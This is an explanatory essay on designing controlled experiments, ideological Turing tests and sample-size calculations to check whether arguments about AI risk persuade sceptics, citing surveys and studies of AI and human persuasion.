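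A control group chatted with the AI about something irrelevant, such as whether cats are better than dogs. This guards against mistaking *regression to the mean* for persuasion. Someone who gives an unusually extreme answer the first time, perhaps on a whim, will tend to give a more ordinary one the second time, whatever happens in between. In a before-and-after poll on AI risk, a person who types 60% without much thought may likewise type 40% five minutes later, and the pollster will wrongly attribute the drop to the text in between.

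The success with conspiracy theories may not carry over to arguments about AI risk. If someone thinks the Moon landings were faked, a chatbot can point to the rocks that the astronauts brought home. It has no comparable evidence to offer a person who doubts that AI will seek power, or one who is sure that it will, because much of that dispute is about what future systems will be like.

People's trust in the chatbot also matters. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a chatbot tried to shift people's views over at least three exchanges. Some participants first read a general warning, and in one study others also learned the chatbot's specific motives. As the title indicates, the warnings helped people resist. Arguments about AI risk could therefore have a larger effect in an experiment that hides the chatbot's purpose than in public,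 where people know who is making the arguments and why.

### Researchers, the public and support for policy

No experiment here gave the same text to researchers and the public, so any comparison between them is rough. In the tests that had a control, neither group changed their views much. The larger effects come from Wilson's pilot and the Harvard event, neither of which had a control.

The public also starts from a higher estimate than AI researchers do. Its median in the AI Impacts poll was 11%, compared with 5% among researchers asked a similar question in 2023. Arguments may do little to raise the public's estimates partly because many people already consider the risk substantial, even if they rarely think about it.

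Support for a policy depends on more than belief in the risk. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment from an Oxford master's dissertation, which presented existential risk to 1,200 Americans using different emotional appeals. Fear raised people's perception of the risk the most and was a major driver of support for a pause in AI development. But a hopeful message won more support for regulation than a frightening one, because it convinced more people that regulation would work.

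We would expect this if people had an action threshold in mind, since the threshold depends partly on how well a precaution works. Someone who already puts the risk at 11% but thinks regulators are useless has no reason to support regulation. Raising their estimate to 12% won't change that, but evidence that a particular rule works might.

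## How a community can test its arguments on people who disagree

The experiments so far had different weaknesses. The Harvard event gave people an hour with the case for risk but had no control group, for instance, while Severin Field randomised his texts but had few readers for each. A community that wants to know whether its arguments persuade outsiders could combine the better parts of these designs:

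1. Write down the exact claim, and decide whose minds it should change.
2. Ask those people why they disagree, and keep their wording.
3. Check that members of the community can state the objections well enough to pass as sceptics.
4. Let sceptics correct the texts before the experiment starts.
5. Publish the plan for analysing the results.
6. Assign people at random to the argument or to a control text.
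7. Measure what they understood, what they believe and what they choose to do.
8. Ask again several months later.

The claim being tested has to be narrow, because "AI is dangerous" could mean that it spreads lies or that it will kill everyone, and a reader could accept one and reject the other. The audience should be a group that researchers can sample, such as everyone who published at a certain conference last year.

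### Objections in the opponents' own words

The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) reports the reasons of the 342 who disagreed. One researcher sorted the comments into themes, and Moss reviewed them. A comment could fall under several themes.

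| Theme | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown." |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon." |
| People will control it | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans." |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced." |
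| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness." |
| It is science fiction | 2.9% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |

Only two of 342 people objected that AI has no body, so a campaigner who prepared an answer to that objection would have addressed very few of them. The most common objection was partly a reaction to the wording, since the statement puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and many people rejected the comparison. Some of them might still support safety tests for AI. A different text may provoke different objections, so a community should collect objections to the text it plans to use.

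The researchers coded only the responses of people who disagreed. This left out people who chose "don't know" or "neither agree nor disagree", who often wrote that they were unsure or didn't know enough. Some of them are among the people most likely to accept the argument from uncertainty. The theme in the table closest to that argument is "not yet". Moss and Sleegers found it striking that many respondents seemed to think AI's present limits were reason enough not to worry now, without saying how soon those limits might disappear or how long it would take to prepare.

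People may also give reasons that are rationalisations, or have several reasons, so that answering one doesn't change their view. A simple check is to ask each person what they would think if their objection turned out to be wrong. Someone who says their view would stay exactly the same has probably not given the reason that matters most to them.

### Passing as an opponent

Members of the community may still caricature these objections when they restate them. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested a way to check for this in a 2011 Econlib post, *The Ideological Turing Test*. In an *ideological Turing test*, a person tries to pass as someone who holds the opposite view, much as a computer tries to pass as human in an ordinary Turing test. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an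 hour and then vote on who was the impostor.

The judges must not know who wrote each argument. The libertarian law professor Ilya Somin tried to argue as a liberal in front of readers who knew his views, and more of them thought he had failed than succeeded. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he says this was partly because readers were wary.

The test can be too easy to pass with blind judges. In *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols had 902 Americans write at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party, with half of them pretending. Another 746 people guessed which statements were real and did no better than chance. One commenter objected that anybody can write "I am a Republican", and that a real test would let the judges ask questions. The writers also could not predict how convincing they would be, so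 members of a community who feel sure that they understand the sceptics should still take the test.

For *The Ideological Turing Test* (2025), Brand, Brady and Stafford asked 600 people in Britain for reasons on both sides of Brexit, Covid-19 vaccination or veganism. Another 1,200 people rated how much they agreed with each reason without knowing who had written it. A reason written for the side the writer opposed passed if people who held that view agreed with it about as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons from their own side. Between 54% and 71% of these reasons passed, depending on the topic and the side. People who often read about the topic or argued with opponents were no more likely to write reasons that passed, so years of debating AI risk may not teach someone what sceptics think.

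A community should compare the reasons it writes for its opponents with reasons those opponents wrote themselves, because low agreement alone doesn't show that it failed. Non-vegans agreed or strongly agreed with only 32% of the reasons that vegans wrote for them, but they were also lukewarm about reasons from other non-vegans, and 71% of the vegans' reasons passed when measured against those. Brand and colleagues removed sarcastic and insulting remarks before anyone rated the reasons. A community testing itself should leave them in, because mockery is one sign of an impostor.

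For AI risk, ten community members and ten sceptics could each write 300 words on why the danger needs no action now. Other sceptics could then question the writers and guess which of them were sceptics. A dozen guesses would be too few to show much. If sceptics can guess correctly 60% of the time, it takes nearly 200 independent guesses to have a good chance of showing that they do better than a coin toss.

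### Texts and a plan that sceptics accept

Some sceptics should then read everything the participants will see, including the control text and the questions. They should say whether the argument states their objection fairly, whether anything in it is false, and where they would have stopped reading. They don't have to agree with it. Their approval can't show that the argument will persuade anyone, and neither could the ratings in the pilot study by Gates and Burns.

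Hiding who wrote the argument also helps. When Scott Alexander tested essays on AI risk on his own readers, 67% had no idea who wrote theirs, and only about 10% were fairly sure, according to *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. He had chosen readers' overall concern about AI risk as his main measure beforehand, and it rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale.

Choosing the main question in advance keeps researchers from mistaking a chance result for an effect of the argument. If a study asks ten unrelated questions and the argument doesn't affect the answers to any of them, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will show a "significant" result at the usual 5% level. The published plan should name the main question, the smallest change worth caring about, the rules for excluding people, and the result that would count as failure. At least one sceptic should agree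 to the plan before the study starts.

### Understanding, belief and action

The survey should include a few comprehension questions to distinguish readers who reject an argument from those who misunderstood it. Believers and sceptics who understood the text should give the same answers to these questions, which could include what the author assumes about an AI's ability to deceive people. The main analysis should still include people who answer incorrectly. Excluding them would mean the two groups were no longer comparable, because the control group read something else and researchers can't remove the same kind of people from it.

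Beliefs and actions need separate measures. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Chatbots talked to people for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second experiment, this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that most improved people's opinion of a petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 variants in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, although with so few variants a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

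Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. An argument about AI risk could therefore attract many signatures to a petition without persuading any sceptics, so a community testing one should report separately what people who disagreed at the start did afterwards.

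An action used to test the argument should not depend on one side being right. For example, participants could divide £10 between AI safety research, medical uses of AI and a malaria charity, or keep it. Someone who now accepts the argument might still give everything to the malaria charity, so their choice measures something different from belief.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose people's estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and the community wants to detect an average rise of 5 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers usually aim for 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is real. The number of people needed in each group is then:

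n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

Asking for people's estimates before they read anything means the study needs far fewer people, because most of the variation in their later estimates comes from disagreements they already had. If the estimates before and after reading correlate at 0.8, the first estimates account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in the second. That leaves 36%, so about 142 people per group are enough. At a 10% response rate, two groups would take about 2,840 invitations.

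Field's study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had about 22 readers per text. Without an adjustment for readers' first answers, groups that small can reliably detect only effects of about 0.84 standard deviations or more. For the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, that equals a full point on the five-point scale, such as a move from "agree" to "neutral". Adjusting for first answers would lower this to 0.6 points if they correlated at 0.8 with later answers, but that is still a large shift to expect from less than five minutes of reading.

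Only 87 of the 1,090 people Field invited, or 8%, reached the last part of the survey. At that rate the community would need to send about 3,560 invitations, or more than 5,000 if 30% of participants didn't answer the follow-up months later. This is possible, since AI Impacts invited 20,000 researchers in 2023, but no community could do it for every essay it publishes.

Finding out which of two arguments works better is even harder. If one raises estimates by 2 points more than the other, the study needs about 880 people per group to detect the difference, even with the adjustment. Many communities would do better to test one important argument properly than to try to rank ten arguments.

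### Changes that the argument didn't cause

If the study recruits sceptics by asking a large group for estimates and inviting the people who gave the lowest, their answers will tend to rise even if nobody argues with them, because of regression to the mean. If the whole group averages 20% and the two sets of answers correlate at 0.8, people whose first answers averaged 2% will average about 5.6% the second time (20 − 0.8 × 18). That 3.6-point rise is most of the 5-point effect the study is designed to detect.

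Believers picked for their high first answers, averaging 50%, would similarly average about 44% when asked again. A study that brought the two sides together without a control group might therefore report that discussion had narrowed their differences, even if asking them twice would have produced the same result. A control group picked the same way will drift by the same amount, so the difference between the groups still shows the argument's effect.

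A control group removes demand effects only if its members feel the same pressure to please the researchers as the other participants do. The text they read should therefore also look like an argument about AI, as AI Impacts' text about music did. An organisation with no known position on AI risk should send the invitations and run the survey. Anonymity helps too, but Kestin and Soares, whose Harvard survey was anonymous, admit that anonymity can't rule out social pressure.

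Their survey also shows how dropout can distort a result. Before the event 129 people answered, but only 89 of them could be matched to answers from afterwards, and those 89 raised their estimates by an average of 6.4 points. Across all 129, the average rise would be 4.4 points if the missing 40 had not changed their minds, and zero if each of them had lowered their estimate by about 14 points. In a randomised study, dropout is most misleading when an argument irritates sceptics so much that they leave, while the control group stays to the end. The results should therefore include the number who left each group and how far their missing answers could change the conclusion.

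The easiest people to recruit are friends of the community. At Harvard, the median estimate was about 50% before Soares spoke, and 93% of the 89 people already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Alexander's readers had at least chosen to read his blog. Testing an argument on either group can't show how it works on people who would never have come across it, so the sample should come from a list the community did not help make.

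### Why converts are weak evidence of truth

Caplan thought that his test could help show who is right. He argued that a position is more likely to be true if people who can explain it correctly nearly always come to accept it, and less likely if they keep rejecting it. He acknowledged that this criterion is imperfect, and it is also hard to apply to AI risk, because both sides in the 2023 debate could state the other's main arguments and still disagreed.

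Even where the criterion applies, the evidence may be weak. Suppose that a sound argument would persuade 30% of informed sceptics who read it, and an unsound one 20%. Someone who starts out 50% confident that an argument is sound should multiply the odds by 30/20 after seeing it persuade one sceptic, which raises their confidence to only 60%. Seeing it fail to persuade one would instead lower their confidence to about 47%.

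A larger test gives much stronger evidence only if we know how many sceptics an unsound argument would persuade. If 30 out of 100 sceptics are persuaded, the same arithmetic gives odds of about 17 to 1 that the argument is sound. But that assumes an unsound argument would have persuaded only 20%, which nobody knows. If a gifted writer could persuade 30% with an unsound argument, the 30 converts would be no evidence that this one is sound.

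Persuasion depends partly on the persuader's skill, which has no bearing on whether the position is true. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with a range of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations and found the AI systems more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on issues and positions from both sides of American politics. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

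People can persuade themselves of a view they were assigned to argue. In Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, 203 students argued either for their own side of a divisive issue or for the opposite side. Those who wrote for the opposite side moved towards it by 0.91 points on a five-point scale. About two weeks later they were still 0.73 points closer to it than at the start, though this later figure comes from only 13 people. Students who debated for the opposite side also moved towards it, while those who wrote for their own side barely moved. Because a random draw decided who argued against their own view, the shift doesn't show which view was right.

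Community members should therefore record their estimates before they try to pass as sceptics. Otherwise, the writing exercise may change the beliefs that the study measures.

### Testing the community's own members

A community that tests only the arguments for its own view will get better at persuasion without finding out whether it is right. It should also ask sceptics to write the best case against that view, then test that case on its own members, with a control text, the same questions as in its other tests and a follow-up months later. The answers must be anonymous, because members' friendships, jobs or funding may depend on being worried about AI.

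The community should decide in advance what would change its mind. If the best case for risk raises informed sceptics' estimates by 5 percentage points and the best case against it lowers members' estimates by 5, the result favours neither side. If members' estimates fall by 10 points and stay down while the sceptics' estimates don't change, that is weak evidence against the community's view and would justify lowering its estimate a little. The evidence is weak for the reasons already given, and because people who start at 30% have further to fall than people who start at 1%.

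A better reason to revise an estimate would be that a particular premise behind it has failed. Suppose a member's 20% estimate comes from a 40% chance that advanced AI will seek power and a 50% chance that people will then fail to stop it. If a sceptic explains how companies could detect and shut down such a system, and this persuades her to lower the second figure to 25%, her estimate should fall to 10%. If most members who understood the counterargument make a similar change, and the community's best reply doesn't persuade them to reverse it, the community should stop using the old premise and lower every estimate that depended on it.

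If members don't change their minds, that doesn't show they are right, since loyalty would produce the same result. If they fail the ideological Turing test, they should doubt their explanations of why other people disagree, though they could still be right about AI.

### A test of one reply

The argument from uncertainty is a good subject for such a test because the reply to it is narrow: not knowing how large the risk is doesn't by itself justify inaction. The audience could be machine learning researchers who start out agreeing that "nobody knows how large the risk is, so there is no need to act on it yet."

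One group reads a 400-word reply arguing that whether to act depends on a precaution's action threshold as well as on the risk. The reply concedes the sceptics' best point, that expensive or harmful precautions need stronger evidence, and gives no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. The control group reads 400 words on how AI may change music. Both groups rate their agreement or support from 0 to 100 and estimate the probability of a catastrophe as a percentage. The table shows which answers the reply should change, compared with the control text, and which would change if readers only wanted to please someone who seems worried about AI.

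| Question | If readers follow the reply | If they want to please |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how large the risk from AI is, so there is no need to act yet | Down | Down |
| Nobody knows how large the risk from AI is, so we must halt its development | Down, or no change | Up |
| Nobody knows whether a new pesticide harms bees, so there is no need to test it | Down | No change |
| Probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | No change | Up |
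| Companies should have to report serious AI incidents | Up | Up |

The first question is the main one, but only the middle three can distinguish between the two explanations. The reply contains no evidence that AI is dangerous, so if readers raise their estimates of the chance of extinction, they have probably responded to the reply's tone or guessed what the researchers wanted. Someone who has understood the reply should recognise the same mistake in an argument about bees.

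With the earlier assumptions, the test needs 142 people per group. But if only a quarter of the researchers who respond already accept the argument from uncertainty, finding that many would take about 11,360 invitations. The true share could be smaller, since most of the objections in Gates's interviews denied that the risk was large instead of calling it unknown. Choosing people by their first answer also makes the group more alike, which would probably weaken the correlation between their first and later answers and raise the number needed.

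Suppose agreement with the first statement falls by 8 points more than in the control group, agreement with the statement about bees falls by 6, the estimated risk of extinction doesn't change, and half of each change remains three months later. The reply would then have changed how some researchers reason about uncertainty without making them think AI is more dangerous. If they still don't support incident reports, the next step would be to test a text about whether reporting works.

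Members of the community should answer the second question too. Anyone who thinks ignorance alone justifies a halt is making the same mistake as the sceptics who think it justifies doing nothing.
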